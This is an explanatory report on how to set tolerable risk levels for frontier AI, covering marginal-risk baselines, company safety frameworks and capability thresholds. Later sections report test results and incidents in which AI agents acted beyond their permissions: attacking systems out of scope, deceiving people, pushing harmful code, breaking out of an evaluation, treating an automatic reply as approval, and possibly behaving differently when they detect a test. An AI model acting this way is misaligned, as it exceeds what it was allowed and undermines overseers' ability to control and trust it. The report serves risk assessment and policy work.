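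Regulators deal with this by setting separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but they disagree much more about these limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British body considered one in 10,000 unacceptable and one in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, a Swiss office considered even one in a billion unacceptable. An annual probability of one in 10 million would therefore be acceptable by the British figures, but it is a hundred times a frequency the Swiss office already considered unacceptable. The gap may come partly from the different activities and partly from a stronger aversion to very large accidents.

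A limit of this kind also has to specify whose risk it covers. If it allowed each of ten developers a one in 10,000 annual risk of a catastrophe with 1,000 deaths, the public could face a combined annual risk of about one in 1,000. A company can't know whether it has exceeded its share unless somebody has divided the total.

### Weighing the benefits

Copying a limit from another industry assumes that the benefits are comparable too. Koessler and colleagues doubt that any other industry's benefits are comparable to AI's, and suggest that regulators may have to weigh costs and benefits directly. Few have done so. The main exception is shipping, where regulators calculated aviation's economic benefit for each death it risks and applied the same ratio to ships, using company revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that anyone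 can use.

Suppose a model would prevent 5,000 deaths a year by improving medical care, and the only catastrophe it could cause would kill 10 million people. If we count only lives, the expected harm equals the benefit when the annual probability of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000. The tolerable probability should be lower than that, because a safer model might prevent the same 5,000 deaths, and the people who gain from the model may not be the ones it endangers.

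If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the break-even probability is 1 in 1.6 million. If it would also prevent the 10^17 future lives in Kent's calculation, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 20 trillion. The model is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how much weight future people receive.

Future people could also benefit, however. Kent noted that basic research has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves many future lives, and the same is true of AI. If a model reduced the annual risk of extinction from pandemics by one in a million, an equal extinction risk from the model itself would cancel the gain, whatever value one puts on future generations. Such arguments can justify a fairly high tolerance, but they require an estimate of how much the model reduces other risks, which is about as hard to obtain as an estimate of the risk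 it adds.

AI companies have mostly avoided explicit trade-offs. In 2018 Google pledged to go ahead with an application that carried a material risk of harm only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues consider this a very vague risk threshold, since it does not specify how much harm counts or how large a margin is "substantial".

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

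The table below lists the annual limits on the probability of human extinction that follow from the methods above, although most of their inventors did not intend them for AI. The expected deaths are for a population of 8 billion.

| Basis for the limit | Annual probability of extinction | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on natural extinction, from the age of *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 9,200 |
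| Common limit on an individual's risk | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| NRC accident goal, applied to everyone | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| Asteroid test, lower figure | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| Kent, people now alive | 10^-15 | 0.000008 |
| Kent, including future people | 10^-22 | less than a trillionth |

The highest limit is about 10^16 times the lowest, so a critic could fairly say that the method lets people pick whichever number they like. In 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*) asked 166 experts on AI policy about possible grounds for a risk threshold, including public preferences, expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. The respondents generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, but not on how to justify them.

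Early nuclear proposals varied widely as well. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, suggested an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people per year and a design target of one in 100 million. The Atomic Industrial Forum wanted one in 100,000. The NRC's eventual figure for prompt deaths, one in 2 million, lies between Starr's two numbers. No experiment could have shown that this figure was correct, because a tolerance is a decision about how much harm to accept in return for a benefit.

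Choosing a tolerable risk takes judgement even where a reference rate exists. A city that knows the human crash rate still has to decide how much safer robotaxis should be. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are hard for AI, since they involve the value of a life, what is owed to future generations and how cautious to be when little is known. They add that companies already make these judgements implicitly each time they release a model. Declining to state a number leaves the decision with the developer and makes it harder for anyone else to object.

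A fair procedure can make up for some of the arbitrariness. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a proposal for comment, and then tried out its goals for two years before adopting a final version. The final version still contained a 0.1% figure that nobody could derive, but opponents had a chance to argue for a different one. Most respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues thought that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

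The wide range is also less important because people can use a limit without agreeing exactly where it belongs. Every figure in the table is below 1 in 800,000. If a credible estimate put a model's annual risk of causing extinction at 1 in 1,000, the model would fail all six tests, and the dispute between Kent and the supporters of the asteroid test would not affect the decision. The choice of limit would matter only if a model's estimated risk fell between the lowest and highest figures.

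The NRC's advisory committee handled such a range by giving each of its risk limits as two numbers, an upper one above which a reactor would be unacceptable and a lower one as the goal. Many industries now do much the same, and require companies whose risk falls between the two to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth. A legislature could set the upper number for extinction from AI at one in a million per year, which few people would call too strict, and leave the argument about 10^-15 for later.

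## Measuring added risk against a world without the model

A limit such as one in a million per year applies to the whole risk of a catastrophe. A developer deciding whether to release a model often asks a narrower question, which is how much the release would raise that risk. The increase is called the **marginal risk**:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in a chosen world without it

Measuring the risk a model adds is the closest equivalent frontier AI has to the human driver baseline. Crash researchers compare streets with robotaxis to the same streets with human drivers. Similarly, an AI developer can compare a world where attackers have its model with one where they don't. The developer doesn't need a record of AI catastrophes to do this, but it does need to decide what the world without the model contains.

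### Choosing the comparison

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Amazon's safety framework includes another baseline, existing tools "such as internet search".

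The choice can decide the result. In the invented example below, someone attempting a dangerous task succeeds 10% of the time with the new model.

| World without the model | Chance of success there | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A person with no help | 1% | 9 percentage points |
| A person with internet search | 4% | 6 points |
| Everything available before modern AI, including hired experts | 5% | 5 points |
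| The developer's previous model | 8% | 2 points |
| A competitor's model | 10% | none |

Comparing the model with an unaided person exaggerates its effect, because almost every attacker can search the internet. Comparing it with the previous model shows what the latest release changed, but includes the risk from all earlier releases in the baseline. Comparing it with a competitor's model can make the new one look harmless even when both double an attacker's chance of success compared with before modern AI.

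For an ordinary workplace task, the baseline is usually obvious. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it replaces, even when nobody knows which of them is right. Its example is an organisation that has two people score each application and wants to replace one of them with a language model. The method assumes that the organisation already accepts the risk of using two people. That is reasonable for a review process that has run for years without serious trouble, but harder to defend for biological or cyber attacks, because people put up with the existing risk without ever having agreed to it.

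### Why the increase should be absolute

Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, but they want the increase stated in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year in some country and sharks kill one, the first rise means 5,000 more deaths a year and the second means one more every 20 years.

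An experiment can often measure a relative increase without harming anyone. Researchers give some people a model, withhold it from others, and compare how many succeed at a task. To convert the ratio into an absolute increase in catastrophes, they need to know how often catastrophes would happen without the model. They therefore still lack a reference rate, although for some harms the rate they need is one from before AI.

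### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind. The trial tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work similar to that needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. It ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

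The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search engines. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. They received objectives for the tasks but no protocols or teaching. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

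The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The trial found no sign that LLMs helped people do so.

The trial was also unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. They calculated afterwards that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

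They then added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, but a tenfold increase per task would be hard to reconcile with it. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

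The trial measured what LLM access adds to internet access for motivated beginners in an equipped laboratory. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, and the trial did not test whether LLMs help experts. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the result describes the models' abilities rather than the protected products most customers use.

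More skilled users might have benefited more. Two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The study used mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Developers have since released much more capable models, and the upper limit of 2.62 may not hold for them.

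The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the result.

Even a precise ratio would leave the added risk uncertain. Suppose that without LLMs the annual chance of novices causing a mass-casualty biological attack is 1 in 1,000, and that LLMs multiply it by 1.42. The added risk is:

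0.001 × (1.42 − 1) = 0.00042, or about 1 in 2,400 per year

If the starting chance is 1 in a million, the same ratio adds only about 1 in 2.4 million. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the added risk, the model would fail in the first case and pass easily in the second. Using the top of the interval, 2.62, makes the added risk about four times as large in both cases, but the two starting chances differ by a factor of 1,000.

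A trial also fixes in advance the number of people who try. If LLMs led twice as many people to attempt an attack, the overall multiplier would be 2.84 instead of 1.42. Both the starting rate and the number of attempts have to come from another source, such as a causal risk model.

### Baselines that move

Human drivers change slowly enough that a benchmark from recent years stays useful. The latest AI model may be out of date within months, so a developer who compares each release with the previous one changes the baseline every time.

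Suppose the annual risk of some catastrophe starts at 100 in a million, and each of five successive releases raises the current risk by 10%. The developer has promised that no release will add more than 20 in a million.

| Release | Annual risk, per million | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 121 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 133 | 12 | 33 |
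| 4 | 146 | 13 | 46 |
| 5 | 161 | 15 | 61 |

Every release meets the commitment, but five successive increases of 10% raise the risk by 61% (1.1^5 = 1.61). Stating the increases in absolute terms doesn't prevent this. A single release with the same improvements would have added 61 in a million and failed. A limit of 20 in a million on the total increase since the start would have stopped the second release.

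*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem across the industry. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. With post-AI baselines, each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than those already available, even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers name their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets that high.

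The pre-AI baseline also has problems. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that moving baselines can cause "risk creep", but argues that a permanently fixed baseline could handicap careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. An analyst could answer this objection by updating the baseline for other changes, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, while still leaving out AI. The competitive objection is harder to answer because it concerns a company's position relative to its rivals rather than the size of the risk.

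A pre-AI world will also become harder to reproduce. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's internet group reported occasionally using AI tools anyway. Excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions, but researchers running a similar trial in ten years may struggle to find people who learned their skills without AI.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with appropriate base cases. In the example above, the fifth release adds a fairly small amount of risk over the fourth but a large amount over the starting point. If a developer published both figures, the growth would be much harder to hide.

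### Competitor clauses in company frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for frontier AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a clause may let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

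Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, the company could relax its safeguards only if it rigorously confirmed that a rival's system was dangerous and less protected, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change, and remained more protective than the rival. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed a similar adjustment, on the grounds that the company's own contribution to the risk would then be small, and committed the company to pressing the US government to regulate. At the time, Anthropic also used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed how dangerous a model was without safeguards, so it was using both kinds of baseline for different decisions.

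Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". When version 3.0 came out in February, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that earlier versions had also warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

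The new policy also introduced periodic Risk Reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these should disclose when a model poses a serious absolute risk, even if it adds little to what rivals' models already make possible. If the reports are candid, this would address part of the moving-baseline problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also warns that other companies may use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

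A company that invokes a competitor clause has to know a lot about a competitor's model. In May 2025 Anthropic was still unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the capability threshold for stricter protections, and it would know less about a rival's model. Williams and colleagues add that companies may keep some safeguards confidential, so a rival could easily underestimate those safeguards.

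Even with perfect information, weaker safeguards leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition is doubtful, because one model may be good at a step where the other fails. Accidents are different because a second careless model exposes more people to errors, such as dangerous medical advice, whatever its rival does.

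Koessler and colleagues identify another problem when companies include their rivals' expected models in the baseline. Each company could behave recklessly partly because it correctly expects the others to do the same.

### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, argues that the concept of marginal risk makes unacceptable risks look reasonable. He compares AI developers to laboratories that modify viruses. If a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, the existence of another equally careless laboratory doesn't make its conduct acceptable.

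The laboratory comparison is a good reply to "everyone else is doing it", but a correct calculation of marginal risk would also show that the laboratory's risk is unacceptable. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them, so the second adds roughly 10 percentage points. When the risks are small and independent, the presence of one careless laboratory barely reduces the risk that another adds.

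Marginal risk is more misleading when the risks are large. Suppose each of three developers independently has a 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The total risk is 87.5%, and removing any one developer would lower it to 75%. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim to add only 12.5 percentage points. These contributions sum to 37.5 points, which leaves 50 points of risk that no developer counts.

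Krueger also argues that a developer can meet any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps, and that the steps of different developers add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, it grows by about 10% a month and more than triples within a year. He adds that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share of the total might be a third to a tenth. Dividing a risk of human extinction by ten would hardly make it acceptable. He concedes that this rough division overstates each share when dangers overlap or the developers' systems share the same flaws.

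There is still a good case for measuring marginal risk. A developer controls its own release, not the dangers that already exist, and it makes little sense to withhold a useful model because it can repeat information already in libraries. Williams and colleagues consider the approach sensible in general, partly because a difference is usually easier to measure than a total, but they criticize the competitor baseline. Krueger's objection goes further, but it is mostly a reason to add a limit on total risk, which someone other than the individual developers would have to monitor. It isn't a reason for developers to ignore the risk their own releases add.

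### Which risks can borrow a baseline

The case for borrowing a baseline is strongest for cyberattacks, because there is a record of them from before AI. Analysts can combine that record with tests of how much a model helps an attacker, although both are uncertain.

Researchers can measure how much a model helps with biological attacks, as the laboratory trial did, but the starting rate is very uncertain. A developer could use a low ratio to argue that its model changes little, but the ratio alone would not show that the added risk is below one in a million per year.

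Loss of control has no such baseline. A world without AI systems contains no risk that one of them will escape its developer, so the subtraction becomes:

marginal risk = risk with the model − 0

If a danger would not exist without the model, the baseline is zero and the added risk is the whole risk. The comparison therefore doesn't make the risk any easier to estimate, and a percentage increase is undefined. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend using marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, rather than for new ones, such as rogue AI. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes the risks of autonomous behaviour as entirely novel, unlike chemical, biological and cyber threats.

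Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't solve the problem. Engineers might have good reason to think that a new model is half as likely to escape as the old one, but they still don't know how likely the old one was to escape. A competitor's model is no better as a baseline. Williams and colleagues consider two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1.99%, so the second model adds almost its full risk, and escaped models might also help each other.

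Human misconduct provides a partial comparison. A bank could compare how often an AI agent moves money without permission with how often its employees do. But employees cannot copy themselves onto thousands of servers, so the bank's records would not help anyone estimate how often an AI's escape of that kind would end in mass death.

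## Limits on hazards instead of harm

A **hazard** is a condition or event that can lead to harm but is not itself the harm. Ice on a road and a melting reactor core are both hazards. Hazards are usually more common than the disasters they can cause, so people can observe them without waiting for a disaster. The NRC relied on this when it set a limit on core damage alongside its goals for deaths.

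Developers and regulators of frontier AI can limit two kinds of hazard. The first is a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. The second is a dangerous event, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) attacking a system it had no permission to access. A limit could cap how often such events happen. Koessler and colleagues observe that the likelihood of potentially harmful events is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of harm, but that it is even harder to decide how many of them to accept.

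### From a capability finding to a safeguard

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all followed the same basic rule, in which the company tests a model for a dangerous ability and a result above some level triggers stronger safeguards.

OpenAI has two main levels, High and Critical. Its 2025 text groups safeguards against misuse under three aims: resisting attempts to get around the model's refusals, monitoring for harmful use, and restricting some abilities to vetted users. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development if it lacks adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and pairs them with levels from a RAND scale of security against model theft.

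Anthropic's policy of May 2025 used numbered safety levels. At level 3, the protections had to make it highly unlikely that realistic attackers could consistently get information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. The 2026 rewrite softened the commitments, so a finding about a model's capabilities now leads less automatically to a particular safeguard.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went through the whole sequence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

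OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which broadly means that a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company responded with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of sessions in which it uses tools, and extra controls to detect unauthorised behaviour.

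OpenAI could do all this without estimating how likely Astra was to contribute to a catastrophe. The 2025 framework also described the required security in detail for High models but not for Critical ones, as Stelling and colleagues had pointed out. Outsiders therefore could not have used the framework to predict which protections Astra would get or to judge whether those protections were enough.

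### Why developers test abilities instead of estimating risk

The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds as a compromise because capabilities are more closely linked to risk than training compute is, and are easier to measure than risk itself.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, shows that a hazard can be measured by experiment. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 put the true success rate in this test above 78% with 95% confidence. The median run cost $168. No experiment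 at any price could give a comparable figure for the probability of a catastrophe.

But the test also shows that an ability alone doesn't establish how large a risk is. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The models ran without their safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

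The result could be too low as well as too high. AISI considers it a minimum, because the model could achieve more with a larger budget or human guidance. Developers therefore need a safety margin, since one that sets a threshold exactly where danger begins may discover too late that its tests underestimated the model.

Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds because they mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one sells access to anybody while the other serves only 50 vetted security firms. Both models cross the same threshold, but the first company's model probably carries much more risk. Safeguards based only on that threshold could be too weak for the first company and needlessly strict for the second.

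### The unstated tolerance

A capability threshold implies a risk tolerance, because a company that requires extra safeguards only above some level has accepted the risk from models just below it. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and their results suggest that companies rarely say what that risk is. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

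Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%. xAI named a severity of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but no company, including xAI, gave a maximum probability for the harm. Many thresholds also used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful.

The total scores deserve some scepticism. All the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write one of the frameworks. Their benchmark, which one of them had helped propose, was demanding and based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored the presence of a commitment rather than its quality, and they finished before Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026. None of this affects the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

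### Deriving a capability threshold from a tolerance

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the ways an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. They use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back within it.

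In the invented example below, the tolerance for one kind of attack is 1 in 10,000 per year, and ten groups a year would attempt the attack with the model's help.

| Model's ability | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Annual risk without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | none |
| Intermediate | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 80% |
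| Advanced | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 99% |

The capability threshold belongs somewhere between "basic" and "intermediate". The calculation also gives a pass mark for the safeguards that a tester could check, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get around a model's refusals. Stelling and colleagues found almost nothing like this in the company frameworks.

Koessler and colleagues see other advantages. A company could apply the same tolerance to biological and cyber risks, instead of accidentally being strict about one and lax about the other. If it commits to a number before estimating a model's risk, it will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model has is acceptable.

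The threshold is weak because it also depends on inputs that more thorough testing of the model wouldn't reveal, such as how many groups attempt the attack. If 1,000 groups attempted it instead of ten, even the basic model would exceed the tolerance by a factor of ten, and the threshold would have to be lower. Koessler and colleagues say that governments, not AI companies, hold much of the intelligence about attackers.

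A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose optimistic inputs for its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate different stages of an attack, so that it is harder for any one of them to skew the total. They want the risk tolerance to inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it, because the estimates are still unreliable. Expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design would also inform the choice.

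### Counting dangerous events

A tester needs only a clear definition of an event and enough trials to measure its rate. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). That is a rate of 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%.

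The pooled figure hides a large difference between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% (10–36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.1–15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) |

AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. As OpenAI points out, the instructions listed several systems as out of bounds but did not specify how the agents could and could not use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs without this mistake.

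The most serious actions involved deceiving people and trying to get harmful code into public software. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI does not claim to know how often agents would behave this way elsewhere.

The intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent, which they weren't. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Counting all the Mythos 5 runs as one episode would lower the rate to 1.6% (two episodes in 122 runs), with an interval from 0.2% to 5.8%.

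AISI's next comparison took place in a simulation, so the agents could not reach real systems. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would attack software outside the scope of its task, again with the filters off. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If AISI ran each model 48 times, the smallest equal number that fits both percentages, the interval would be 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol.

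AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

Testing in a simulation is safer than testing on the live internet, but a model may detect the simulation and behave differently, which AISI calls the main limitation of its results. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Campus Technology reports that Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in that reasoning, so this check may become less informative.

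### One model, four rates

Both AISI experiments tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and at least two other tests counted similar events. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that AISI's wider cybersecurity tests recorded how often models tried to cheat by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action. OpenAI ran its own test of whether models stay within an authorised target. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, contrasts that test's results with the independent findings.

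| Test | Event counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Unsanctioned action | 2.9% | Mythos 5: 20.9% |
| AISI, simulation | Completed attack outside the task's scope | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| AISI, wider cyber tests | Attempt to cheat | 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

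Astra looks much more dangerous than Sol in AISI's simulation and much safer in OpenAI's test. Both results could be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations and count different things. But if a regulator simply capped "out-of-scope behaviour" at 10% of runs, Sol would pass two of these tests and fail the other two, while Astra would pass OpenAI's test and fail AISI's.

A limit on an event rate therefore has to specify the test as precisely as the event. The developer should not choose the test, because it could pick one that its model passes. Even an independent test loses value once developers can train their models on it, so the regulator would need to keep changing the test's details without changing its difficulty, which is hard.

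A different weakness of tests based on ordinary work is that they can miss serious events that are rare or arise only in unusual situations. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a test of that size produced no serious event, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 18,000 tasks. A service that handled 100 million such tasks a year could still have as many as about 5,600 serious events. The result would also be weak evidence about unusual situations, where a model may behave worse. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects strongly to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from tests on mundane tasks.

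### From dangerous events to catastrophes

To connect an event rate to a risk tolerance, an analyst needs to know how often the event leads to a catastrophe:

annual risk of catastrophe = hazardous events per year × probability that one such event ends in catastrophe

For small risks, dividing the tolerance by that probability gives the permitted number of events. The next table does this for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year. The last column uses the rule of three to show how long a developer would have to go without an event to confirm that it met the limit.

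| Hazardous events that end in catastrophe | Permitted events per year | Event-free years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.3 |

Confirming the catastrophe limit directly would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. A limit on hazardous events shortens the wait to 30 years if one event in 1,000 leads to catastrophe, but only to 3,000 years if one in ten does. Hazard limits are therefore easiest to check for events that rarely lead to catastrophe.

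Nobody has measured the probability in the first column. Even if regulators agreed on a tolerance and testers measured the event rate perfectly, the permitted rate would still be uncertain by a factor of 100 or more. As long as none of the events has ended in catastrophe, counting them cannot establish this probability, so analysts would have to estimate it with a causal model.

The calculation also works in reverse. Between July and September 2026, at least four episodes became public in which AI agents acted against outside systems without permission. Help Net Security describes two breaches involving OpenAI agents, one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one at the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. In the third episode, Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations during the company's own tests, which are counted here as one episode. The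 fourth episode was AISI's.

With four such episodes a year, the risk stays within 1 in 10,000 only if fewer than 1 in 40,000 of them would end in catastrophe. That may be true, since most of these episodes could be minor. But four episodes without a catastrophe show only that the proportion is probably below 53%.

The proportion could also change. An agent that breaks into a network in 2028 may be able to do far more damage than one that did so in 2026. A cap of ten events a year could therefore be strict enough for one generation of models and much too lax for the next.

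### Precursors and the Hugging Face incident

A **precursor** is an observed event that completes part of a path to catastrophe. Precursor analysis looks at how far each event went, instead of treating all hazardous events as equally dangerous. The analyst lists the steps on the path, records which of them happened, and estimates the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of observation gives an estimate of the annual catastrophe rate:

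estimated catastrophes per year = sum of the precursors' conditional probabilities ÷ years observed

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had breached its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents in AISI's July runs already had internet access, so they didn't have to escape, and their most serious attempt failed when a person refused the code. The two incidents are therefore evidence about different barriers between testing and mass harm.

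Before July, an analyst building a risk model had to guess whether agents could complete the early steps outside a laboratory. The Hugging Face incident shows that they can. To estimate a rate, the analyst would also need the number of comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had run 1,000, one breakout would imply a rate of 0.1%, with an interval from 0.003% to 0.6%.

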